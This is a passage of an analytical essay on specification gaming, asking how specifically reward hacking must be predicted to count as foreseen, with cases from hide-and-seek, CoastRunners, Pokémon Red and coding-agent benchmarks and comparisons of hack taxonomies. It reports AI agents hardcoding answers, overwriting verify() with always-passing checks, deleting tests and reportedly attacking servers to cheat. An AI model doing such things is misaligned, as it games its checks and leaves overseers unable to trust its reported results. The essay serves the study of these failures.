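# How specifically must a learned behavior be predicted to count as foreseen?

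## The question and three behaviors that raise it

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective set for an AI system without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is fairly difficult, the arm collected the reward by flipping the block over so that its bottom face pointed upward. Recent papers mostly call such behavior reward hacking.

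The arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher number, called the reward. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. For the arm, the height of a face stood in for stacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that in systems people use every day, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's output) stands in for working code. Gaming becomes possible wherever a program can score well on the proxy without doing what the designer wants.

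People who rely on a trained system would like to know what goals it has. A goal hypothesis is a candidate answer, judged by how well it predicts the system's behavior. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a calculation. Its running example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. The hypothesis "it wants the cheese" yields a family of forecasts, one for each level of competence, and the best of them gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this forecast assigns to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference,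 0.19, measures how far the mouse is directed at the cheese, and a mouse that never missed would score 0.69. The rival hypothesis "it wants to go right" scores zero because this mouse goes right exactly half the time, which a coin toss predicts equally well.

The calculation can score a goal only after someone has written it down, however well that goal would have predicted the behavior. Anyone inferring a system's goals from its behavior therefore needs a list of candidates first. MacDermott and colleagues consider an investigator who has only a vague suspicion, for instance that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences in some way. They propose searching a whole class of utility functions, which are numerical descriptions of goals a system might have, but someone still has to define the class.

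Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question such lists in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Measures of this kind assume that an investigator can list the possible goals, and they offer no clear way to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. Even a good list would not be enough to identify an agent's goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behavior can in principle do so, but only under the strong assumptions that the observer sees everything and can design new environments at will, and that the agent pursues its goal optimally and carries it over perfectly to each new setting.

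Warnings such as "it may game the reward" and "it may exploit the environment" are on every list of possible behaviors, and they apply to almost any system that learns from a score. Three well-documented cases show how different a system's specific behavior can be from what such a general warning would lead someone to expect.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The arena held walls, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place. The hiders received a reward of +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward specifically for using boxes or ramps. Each game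 lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The designers believed this would be the last stage, but at around 380 million games the seekers started bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. The team called this box surfing.

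It worked because the designers had made an agent's movement action apply a force to its own body, even when it wasn't touching the ground. Grabbing an object bound the agent to it, so an agent that stood on a box, held on and moved took the box along. A person cannot do this, because a person standing on a crate can push only against the crate.

The hiders also found an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising episodes from machine learning, describes how they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This worked because MuJoCo, the physics engine that computed how everything in the arena moved, simulated collisions inaccurately. Box surfing, by contrast, followed from a rule about movement, so knowing about either exploit would have been little help in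 guessing the other.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and fort building, and none of the first four stages surprised them, but box surfing did. In a post about the experiment, OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The team seems to have been ambivalent about surfing. Baker and colleagues count it among the six stages that show growing skill, but in their closing discussion they also list it among the ways the agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment.

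*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which Baker and colleagues cite, collects 32 anecdotes about programs that evolve by simulated selection. One of its four groups consists of cases in which evolution found and exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware. Anyone who had read it could have given a general warning, before training began, that the agents might exploit flaws in the simulator. But no one is known to have predicted that a seeker would climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, take hold of it and ride it to the shelter. The rules that made this possible were all in the environment the designers had built, but no one had put them together.

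### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained an agent on that score. Clark and Amodei report that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

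The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

This happened because targets come back after a hit and three of them stood where a boat could circle. Dharna and colleagues think that with a slightly different layout, or without the lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without studying the environment it operates in. That seems right, because someone who read only the scoring rule could have suspected trouble but would have had no reason to think of a lagoon.

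Accounts of the case differ on where the points for targets came from. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The difference affects who could have foreseen the behavior, because a designer who invents a reward must at least think about what it rewards, while one who adopts an existing score may never have checked.

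The broad warning came six months before the post about the boat, in a paper that Amodei also co-wrote. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) noted that learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. It also imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up and therefore makes messes on purpose. In both the robot and boat cases, the reward is attached to an event that can happen again, and the agent makes it happen again. This is a good warning, and much narrower than "it may game the reward." Even so, Amodei was among those who wrote, half a year later, that they had assumed the score would track the race.

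The record contains no prediction like "the targets in CoastRunners reappear, three of them are within reach of one another in a lagoon, and the boat will stay there." To make that prediction, someone would have had to check which rewards in this game repeat and where. The cleaning robot example was a reason to check, but nothing in the post indicates that anyone did.

### Coding agents and their tests

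The boat is a decade old, and the hide-and-seek agents ran on a network of 1.6 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. But specification gaming persists in the agents of 2026, which are large language models that write and run code. One common form is interfering with the tests that grade their work.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark to study this. They took 154 hard programming problems and gave the agent, for each one, a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, a set of test cases, and the script that runs the solution against them. The agent could read, edit and run all four. The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking:

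- *Hardcoded test cases.* The agent's program handles some or all of the test cases in a way that is no general solution to the problem. It may contain the special cases in its own code, or it may read the expected answers out of the test file.
- *Modified testing procedure.* The agent changes the test cases or the code that runs them, for example so that the script accepts different answers or skips some of the tests.

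Gabor and colleagues distinguish a third kind of behavior from these. One program computed the answer by brute force for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for larger ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually correct. They call this a heuristic solution and consider it undesirable, but they do not count it as reward hacking because it might be the best effort of an agent that could not solve the problem.

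Hardcoding was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex did it in 0.7 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1 percent, and Google's Gemini CLI in none. The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, Codex hardcoded four (44 percent), Claude Code three (33 percent) and Gemini CLI two (22 percent). One of the nine asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, every positive number paired with 1 qualifies, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1, which only a hardcoded program could be expected to print. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the rate rose sharply for all three agents.

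Gemini CLI also deleted the test files after its solution had passed in 3.4 percent of the problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues suspect that training had taught it to clean up its own test files, and they don't count these deletions as reward hacking. If an agent deleted the files before passing, it would look just like cheating. "It wants the tests to pass" and "it wants to leave a tidy folder" are different hypotheses about the same act, and the timing of the deletion helps to tell them apart. The wording of a goal hypothesis matters because an investigator who had listed only "tampers with tests" would have treated both as the same behavior.

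Test gaming was already well known by 2025. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When used to fix a sorting program, GenProg made it always return an empty list, which passed because the tests did not count an empty list as out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the target output, and the test function then gave perfect scores. Gabor and colleagues therefore foresaw this class of exploit and designed the folder to make it easy. But no one is known to have predicted that Gemini CLI would pass its tests and then delete them, or on which problems Codex would write the answers into its code.

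The prediction "It may cheat on its tests" has come to cover a very wide range of behavior, from a program that returned an empty list to an attack on another company's servers. Rogero reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to reward hack in about 80 percent of its tries at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another benchmark, and the audit classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as coming from looking up a known answer. In July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

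### Which of the two is foresight?

The general sentence was easy to write each time and turned out to be true. The specific one would have told the designers what they were going to see. Which of them deserves the name of foresight, and is the general one worth anything? (In all three cases the designers knew the reward and were at most surprised by a way of earning it, which is different from failing to foresee the goal that a system comes to pursue.)

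The general prediction "this reward can be gamed" deserves little credit, partly because it fits nearly every system and so tells us little about any one of them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all possible policies (rules for choosing actions, including random ones), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any proxy can therefore be gamed in principle, but the theorem does not show that training will find the bad policy or what that policy looks like. Dharna and colleagues similarly write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

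On the other side, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues against treating each case as a separate blunder by a careless designer. If wrong objectives arise from general causes, such as a reward that depends on what a robot can see, then someone who knows the cause can work on it without predicting the specific incident. It may also be unreasonable to expect that prediction, because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, the false assumptions behind these exploits are often details that never occurred to the designer.

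Hindsight makes the question harder to judge fairly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and asks readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. The bias can also make the experimenters look more prescient than they were, because a vague warning seems to have been about box surfing once people have watched the video. A forecaster could have been much more specific than "it may exploit the simulator" without predicting the exact ride on the exact box, by naming a class of exploit or the mechanism behind it.

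## Describing one behavior at several levels of detail

A scale of four steps runs from the widest description of a behavior to the narrowest:

- *Broad category:* the widest description, such as "games the reward" or "exploits the environment".
- *Exploit class:* a kind of weakness, such as simulator bugs, repeatable rewards or editable tests.
- *Mechanism:* the particular feature that makes an exploit work.
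- *Instance:* the behavior as it occurred in one system and one environment.

The easiest way to describe a past behavior at each level of the scale is to start with the specific instance and remove details. In the game CoastRunners, OpenAI's boat circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Removing the game, the lagoon and the number three leaves a mechanism in which targets reappear after a hit and are close enough together for a boat to keep hitting them. Removing the targets leaves an exploit class, a reward that the agent can collect more than once. Removing the repetition leaves only the claim that the boat games the reward.

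Coding agents have tampered with tests in many ways. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets, includes a clear example. OpenAI's model o4-mini had to solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The model had access to a solution file and a test file. In some runs it replaced the test's verify() function with a check that always passes, although nobody had told it to cheat.

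| Step | Hide-and-seek | Boat race | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | Exploits the environment | Games the reward | Exploits the environment |
| Exploit class | Simulator bugs, including unrealistic rules of movement | Repeatable rewards | Editable tests |
| Mechanism | An agent can push its own body along without touching the ground, and gripping an object binds the agent to it | Targets reappear after a hit, and several stand within one turning circle | The agent can write to the file that holds the check, and the scorer runs the edited file |
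| Instance | A seeker climbs a locked ramp, steps onto a box, grips it and rides it to the hiders' shelter | The agent circles a lagoon in CoastRunners and hits three targets as they reappear | o4-mini, set a Countdown puzzle, replaces verify() with a check that always passes |

Each step divides the one above it into narrower cases, so a lower description implies the higher one. A boat that keeps hitting the same reappearing targets is collecting a repeatable reward, and a boat that does this instead of racing is gaming the reward. A higher description never implies a particular lower one, because different behaviors can fit it. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list maintained by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, includes several other agents that exploited repeatable rewards. In the arcade game Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first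 enemy. A pinball agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth across a high-scoring switch. A soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it. Someone who had warned of repeatable rewards would have been right in all of these cases, but could not have derived any of the specific behaviors from that warning.

The implication also depends on wording. Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, yet the movement action did what the designers had programmed it to do. If a simulator bug is code that fails to do what its programmer intended, box surfing is not one, and the description of its mechanism no longer implies the description of its class. The implication holds only if the class is widened to include unrealistic rules of movement.

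Computer security has a similar scale. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of more than 900 weaknesses in which each precise weakness has a more abstract parent. Its four levels are pillar, class, base and variant. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* defines each level by how many dimensions a description covers, such as behavior, property, technology and resource. A pillar typically covers one or two dimensions, and a base weakness covers two or three. "Uncontrolled resource consumption", an example in MITRE's glossary, is a class weakness because it names an issue and a behavior but applies to any type of resource.

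Counting dimensions also roughly works for specification gaming. "Games the reward" names only a behavior. "Repeatable rewards" adds what the agent exploits, the mechanism adds the property that makes it exploitable, and the instance adds the system and the place. MITRE's levels all describe kinds of weakness, so they correspond to the first three steps. Analysts map a vulnerability in an actual product to a weakness at one of these levels. *CWE Relationships*, a third-party guide, warns against mapping vulnerabilities to pillars because pillars are too general.

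### One act, several classifications

The scale measures how narrow a description is, but it doesn't determine how to divide behaviors into categories. Even MITRE's careful hierarchy places some weaknesses under several parent categories. For example, the use of a hard-coded credential, such as a password written into a program, falls under weak credentials, an administrator's lack of control over security, and the use of an unchanging value where circumstances change. People have likewise classified specification gaming by what the agent exploits, how it does so, and what would fix the problem.

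In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues introduce BenchJack, a tool that audits benchmarks for AI agents. They sort the flaws that agents exploited in past incidents into eight patterns. The verify() edit would count as isolation failure, which occurs when the agent and the program that evaluates it share an environment.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives models tasks that they cannot honestly complete and sorts their cheating into four techniques. A model may edit the tests despite instructions not to, or redefine equality so that any comparison with the expected answer comes out true. It may also have a function count its own calls and return different results for the same input, or recognize the test cases and treat them specially. The verify() edit is an example of the first technique. A designer who reads "cheats on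 tests" as "edits the tests" might only make the test file read-only, which would stop the first technique but not the other three.

Dharna and colleagues use two overlapping categories, each linked to a kind of fix. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent follows the scoring rules without achieving the task's purpose, and designers generally change what they reward. In the second, the environment is flawed. The reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or an omission lets the agent get around the challenge, and designers generally change the environment. They call the boundary between the categories "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

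Two of their cases come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of a small army. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. But units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time, so the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and attack again. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a reward flaw. On the four-step scale, it belongs to the same exploit class as the boat but has a different mechanism.

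In other experiments on this benchmark, the rewards kept rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behavior, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over and fought for them. Because the designers responded by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI no longer intervened, Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an environment flaw. They add that the same behavior would have counted as reward hacking if the designers had instead penalized the agents whenever the built-in AI took over.

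This makes it awkward to check a prediction against the category, because the agents would have behaved identically in either version of the story, and the label depends on a repair that nobody had made when training began. An early form of the hide-and-seek game raises the same problem. The first arena had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Baker and colleagues both enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an environment flaw but say it could easily have gone under the other heading.

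Sources sometimes classify the same behavior differently. Researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues count this as a reward flaw because the viewers' judgment was the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that sorts hacks into four levels by where the exploitation happens, puts "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, next to test rewriting. Both placements are defensible. The researchers' remedy was to add visual cues that helped people judge depth, which changed what the viewers saw but not the reward scheme. If the classification should follow the remedy, the survey's placement is arguably better.

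### How finely existing lists cut

The number of kinds of test cheating varies widely between papers. Gabor and colleagues distinguish two in their benchmark, *ImpossibleBench* distinguishes four, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) distinguishes seventeen. This last paper introduces TRACE, a dataset of coding sessions with a three-level taxonomy of four groups, ten subcategories and 54 fine-grained types.

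The third level divides the subcategory "test modification" into six types. An agent can overwrite a test file so everything passes, weaken an assertion until it is trivially true, or delete failing tests. It can replace a test function with a stub that always reports success, which TRACE calls test mocking and which fits the verify() edit. It can also wrap the test in code that suppresses errors, or extend the time limit so a slow solution passes. "Test modification" is about as narrow as an exploit class. The six types come close to mechanisms, but they all leave out which file an agent could reach and why the scorer would accept the change.

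A finely divided list can still leave large gaps. TRACE's 54 types all concern code, so its finest level includes neither box surfing nor the lagoon. Some entries, such as flooding a program with comments or using a slow algorithm where a fast one is available, would strike many programmers as merely bad code.

The eight patterns of Wang and colleagues are coarser, and they describe benchmarks rather than agents. Besides isolation failure, they are answers shipped with the test, evaluators that execute code the agent controls, language-model judges that an agent can manipulate through its output, weak string matching, gaps in the evaluation logic, reliance on output that the agent can influence, and excessive permissions. Each is an exploit class on the scale, because it identifies a weakness without specifying what an agent will do with it. One exploit can combine several patterns, since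 an agent that shares the evaluator's environment can often also write the output that the evaluator relies on.

Krakovna's list goes to the other extreme by recording individual instances, each with a title, a description and a source, and has no column for categories. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she counts over 70 empirical examples of specification gaming, but the entries don't correspond one-to-one with mechanisms. One row holds four separate hide-and-seek exploits, including one in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle to launch themselves upward. The arcade game Qbert has two rows, one for an agent that repeatedly baited an opponent off a cliff for extra lives, and one for an agent that triggered an unexplained bug that made the platforms blink and sharply raised its score.

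*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) falls between these. It collects 3,632 successful hacks of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Bercovich and colleagues had instructed the models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. They sorted the hacks into eleven categories, which they describe as coarse. A hack can belong to more than one category, and the counts add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 labels per hack. The largest category, "hollow implementation", covers 62 percent of the hacks, so knowing that a hack belongs to it does little to narrow down what the model did.

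### What is lost when lists are merged

Quan and colleagues had to reconcile lists like these to build *RH-Detect*. Their six main categories, which have subcategories, are output style gaming, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. They also published a table showing how they translated each dataset's labels. They translated the *Terminal Wrench* labels as follows.

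| *Terminal Wrench* category | Hacks | What it covers | *RH-Detect* category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with no real logic | Evaluation gaming |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricates the expected output | Evaluation gaming |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Meets the letter of the specification, violates its intent | Evaluation gaming |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the verifier's source code or the answer key | Evaluation gaming |
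| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or patches system tools or libraries | Environment exploitation |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | Evaluation gaming |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes shared state through side channels | Environment exploitation |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds dead code to satisfy an automatic code check | Output style gaming |
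| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scores | Evaluation gaming |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security while reporting compliance | Deception |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presents the exploit as legitimate | Deception |

Six of the eleven categories are merged into evaluation gaming. The subcategories preserve some of the distinctions, but the two most common categories also share a subcategory, "hardcoded lookup". That label is wrong for some of what it covers, because a program with no real logic doesn't have to look anything up.

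Quan and colleagues translated TRACE's labels by their first two digits, which identify TRACE's four large groups. TRACE classifies extending time limits as test modification, so this behavior becomes evaluation gaming, even though *RH-Detect*'s definition of environment exploitation includes altered timeout settings as an example. Comment flooding also becomes evaluation gaming, although a category for gaming by style was available. The translation seems to pair TRACE's first three groups with test modification, hardcoded lookup and coverage gaming (writing only the parts of a program that the tests exercise). Those three categories closely match the three subdivisions of TRACE's first group alone, so Quan and colleagues may have confused one level of the hierarchy with the next. If they applied the translation as printed, an agent that copied its solution from the web would count as gaming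 test coverage.

Merging labels can also add detail that the original labels lack. MALT, a dataset from METR, has a label for runs in which an agent ignores the task's instructions. *RH-Detect* relabels these runs as "test modification", which is more specific than the original label supports, since an agent can ignore instructions in many ways without touching a test. When a MALT run has several labels, *RH-Detect* chooses its category by a fixed order of priority. A run that a reviewer marked as both sabotage and a hardcoded solution is categorized as deception, and its category no longer reflects the hardcoding.

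The verify() edit would be classified differently depending on its source. Quan and colleagues classify the Countdown runs as reward tampering. If the same edit had appeared in TRACE as test mocking, it would have counted as evaluation gaming.

Quan and colleagues asked language models to detect the hacks in the benchmark, and the four stronger models with full coverage judged 98 to 100 percent of the reward-tampering examples correctly. All 334 of those examples, half of them honest runs, appear to come from the Countdown puzzle, so the near-perfect scores cover a single mechanism in a single task, even though the category sounds broad. The same models judged only 54 to 72 percent of the environment-exploitation examples correctly, but that category had at most 43 examples, and a different rule for translating TRACE would have changed which ones it contained. Quan and colleagues record the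 source of every example and keep any written description of the hack, so a careful user can recover part of the detail that the categories leave out.

"It was on the list" is therefore ambiguous until someone names the list and the level. For the verify() edit, it could mean that a survey has a level for hacks of the environment, that *ImpossibleBench* has a technique called modifying test cases, or that Deshpande and colleagues define test mocking. Only the last is specific enough that a designer would have known to look for a test function that always reports success. Box surfing is on Krakovna's list by name, but only because it had already happened. The post by Krakovna and colleagues on DeepMind's blog covers it only as part of a class, the exploitation of simulator bugs, and only if "bug" is taken loosely. TRACE does not include it at any level. Krakovna's list keeps growing, so anyone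 who appeals to it also has to give a date.

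## Deciding whether an earlier statement counts as foresight

After a surprising result, someone often points to a sentence written earlier, in a paper or on a list, and argues that it predicted what happened. Whether it did depends on what a prediction has to do. There are at least four standards one could apply:

- *Coverage:* the statement is true of the behavior. "It may game the reward" covers the boat in the lagoon, because the boat did game the reward.
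- *Derivability:* a competent reader who had the statement and the system's design, but did not know the outcome, could have listed the behavior.
- *Probability:* anyone who believed the statement should have considered the behavior more likely than they otherwise would have. What they otherwise would have thought is the baseline.
- *Action:* designers who took the statement seriously would have changed the design, or at least checked something that they left unchecked.

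Coverage is the easiest standard to meet, and even an uninformative statement can meet it. Derivability is stricter, but it needs a limit on how many possible behaviors the reader may list. A patient reader of "it may exploit the simulator" could list ten thousand possible exploits. Even if box surfing were among them, the statement wouldn't count as a prediction of it.

A statement can meet the action criterion without meeting the other three. The advice "watch the agent play before you trust its score" predicts no behavior, yet following it would have revealed the boat's behavior within minutes. The reverse is also possible, since someone might predict a behavior in full detail that nobody knows how to prevent.

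Because of hindsight bias, only statements written down and dated before the behavior appeared are worth considering under any of these standards.

### The agent that watched the flowers

Pokémon Red is a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large world, trains creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. Peter Whidden trained a reinforcement learning agent to play it. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent looked at the screen and pressed buttons as a human player would, running 40 sessions at once, each lasting two hours of game time.

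The game seldom rewards a player. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader, and by then it is hard to tell which actions helped. Whidden therefore added a reward for novelty. In the account that Dharna and colleagues print, he explains that the program stored shrunken screen images and compared each new screen with them. If no stored image was within a set distance of the new one, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

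This seemed to work at first, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters together kept producing screens that counted as new. Collecting rewards there was much easier than traveling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

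Researchers already called this the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for seeing unfamiliar things may stop in front of a television showing static, because the static never repeats. Dharna and colleagues credit the name to a 2017 paper and date Whidden's work to 2024. But no one is known to have predicted that an agent would stand in the first town of Pokémon Red and watch the flowers. The table applies the four standards to the broad warning, the noisy-TV warning and a prediction this specific.

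| Earlier statement | Coverage | Derivability | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It may game the reward" | Yes | No | Hardly raised | No, because a designer would not know what to change |
| "An agent rewarded for novelty may get stuck watching random change" | Yes | Yes, for a reader who knows the game | Raised, though nobody gave a number | Yes, by setting the threshold with animations in mind |
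| "It will stay in the first town and watch the flowers" (nobody wrote this) | Mostly | Yes, it names the behavior | Raised a great deal | Yes |

The noisy-TV warning passes the derivability test because a reader can apply it by asking what changes on the screen while the agent stays in place. In Pokémon Red, those things are animated scenery, walking characters, and perhaps battles and menus, a list short enough that someone could check it in an afternoon.

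Still, the reader would have to infer a good deal. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap existed only because the agent was rewarded for novelty, the animations were random, and the agent saw raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and color, would not have fallen into it. The reader might also have hoped that shrinking the images would blur away such small movements. From the warning and the design, the reader could conclude that the agent might get stuck, but probably not that it would.

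A prediction that named the flowers, which nobody made, would have been less accurate than it seems. A flower cycles through only a few pictures, so all of them would presumably soon have been in the store of past screens. Whidden attributes the steady supply of new screens to the combination of moving elements, while GamesRadar mentions only the water. It would be odd to require a forecaster to name the flowers when people describing the case afterwards disagree about what the agent was watching.

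On the action standard, foresight would have saved Whidden little effort, since he noticed the problem by studying where the agent was stuck, and he calls the fix easy. Other responses might have worked less well. Dharna and colleagues warn that giving an agent higher-level descriptions instead of pixels may only move the trap to that level. Knowing about one trap also doesn't protect a designer from the next. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-authored, reports that agents in a later version of the project also exploited specific reward signals.

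### Noticing a new possibility

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone considers a possibility for the first time. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count people as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into a decision right then, without gathering evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, a designer who knows about noisy TVs but has not yet thought about flowers is unaware that the agent may watch flowers, even if ten minutes of thought would bring it to mind. Derivability is a looser standard because it allows the reader those ten minutes of thought.

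Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth using the example of a tenant deciding whether to buy an apartment. The tenant has considered two possibilities: the rent may go up, or it may stay the same or fall. Then the tenant realizes that the landlord might sell the apartment. This is expansion, because none of the earlier possibilities covered a sale. Later the tenant hears that interest rates may rise, which would make a mortgage more expensive. Each outcome in which the tenant buys now divides into one with higher rates and one without. This is refinement, because the earlier possibilities already covered these outcomes, only less specifically.

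De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, begins by dividing awareness growth more finely, into three kinds. Someone has received a wrapped book and thinks it is either a novel or a collection of poems. Realizing that the poems might be in prose or in verse is *internal* growth, which divides one of the existing possibilities. Realizing that the book might instead contain short stories is *lateral* growth, which adds a new possibility. Realizing that it might be a paperback or a hardback is *orthogonal* growth, which divides every existing possibility in the same way.

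A designer who expects that the agent will either explore the map or get stuck on visual noise could experience all three kinds of growth. Dividing the noise into television static and looping scenery would be internal growth. Realizing that the agent might instead reset the game over and over would be lateral growth. Asking, for each possibility, whether it will appear early or late in training would be orthogonal growth.

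The same discovery can be internal (a refinement of a listed possibility) or lateral (an expansion of the list), depending on what the designer had already written. The flowers were an expansion for a designer who had written only "explores the map" and "wanders at random", but a refinement for one who had also written "games the reward". Because "games the reward" covers nearly every later surprise of this kind, a designer who says "we had that possibility, only less specifically" may be claiming only that something on the list covered the behavior.

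If a designer also attached a probability to the broad item, that probability should stay the same when the item is divided, according to a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Bradley. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) explains the rule with Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. A person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will be cold and cloudy, then realizes that it may or may not be humid. The chance of cold and cloudy weather should remain 20 percent, shared between the humid and dry versions. Similarly, under Bradley's rule for expansion, if rain and cold was four times as likely as snow and cold before the person thought of mist, it should still be four times as likely afterwards.

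Mahtani objects with two examples that start with the same probabilities. In one, you are staying with your friend Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same apartment. You hear singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a 50 percent chance each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so the chance that a tenant is singing is also 50 percent. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the chance that a tenant is singing must stay at 50 percent, and Bob and the landlord must stay equally likely, the other tenant's chance must be zero. Most people would instead lower the chances for both Bob and the landlord, giving for example 40 percent to each and 20 percent to the other tenant, which raises the chance that a tenant is singing to 60 percent.

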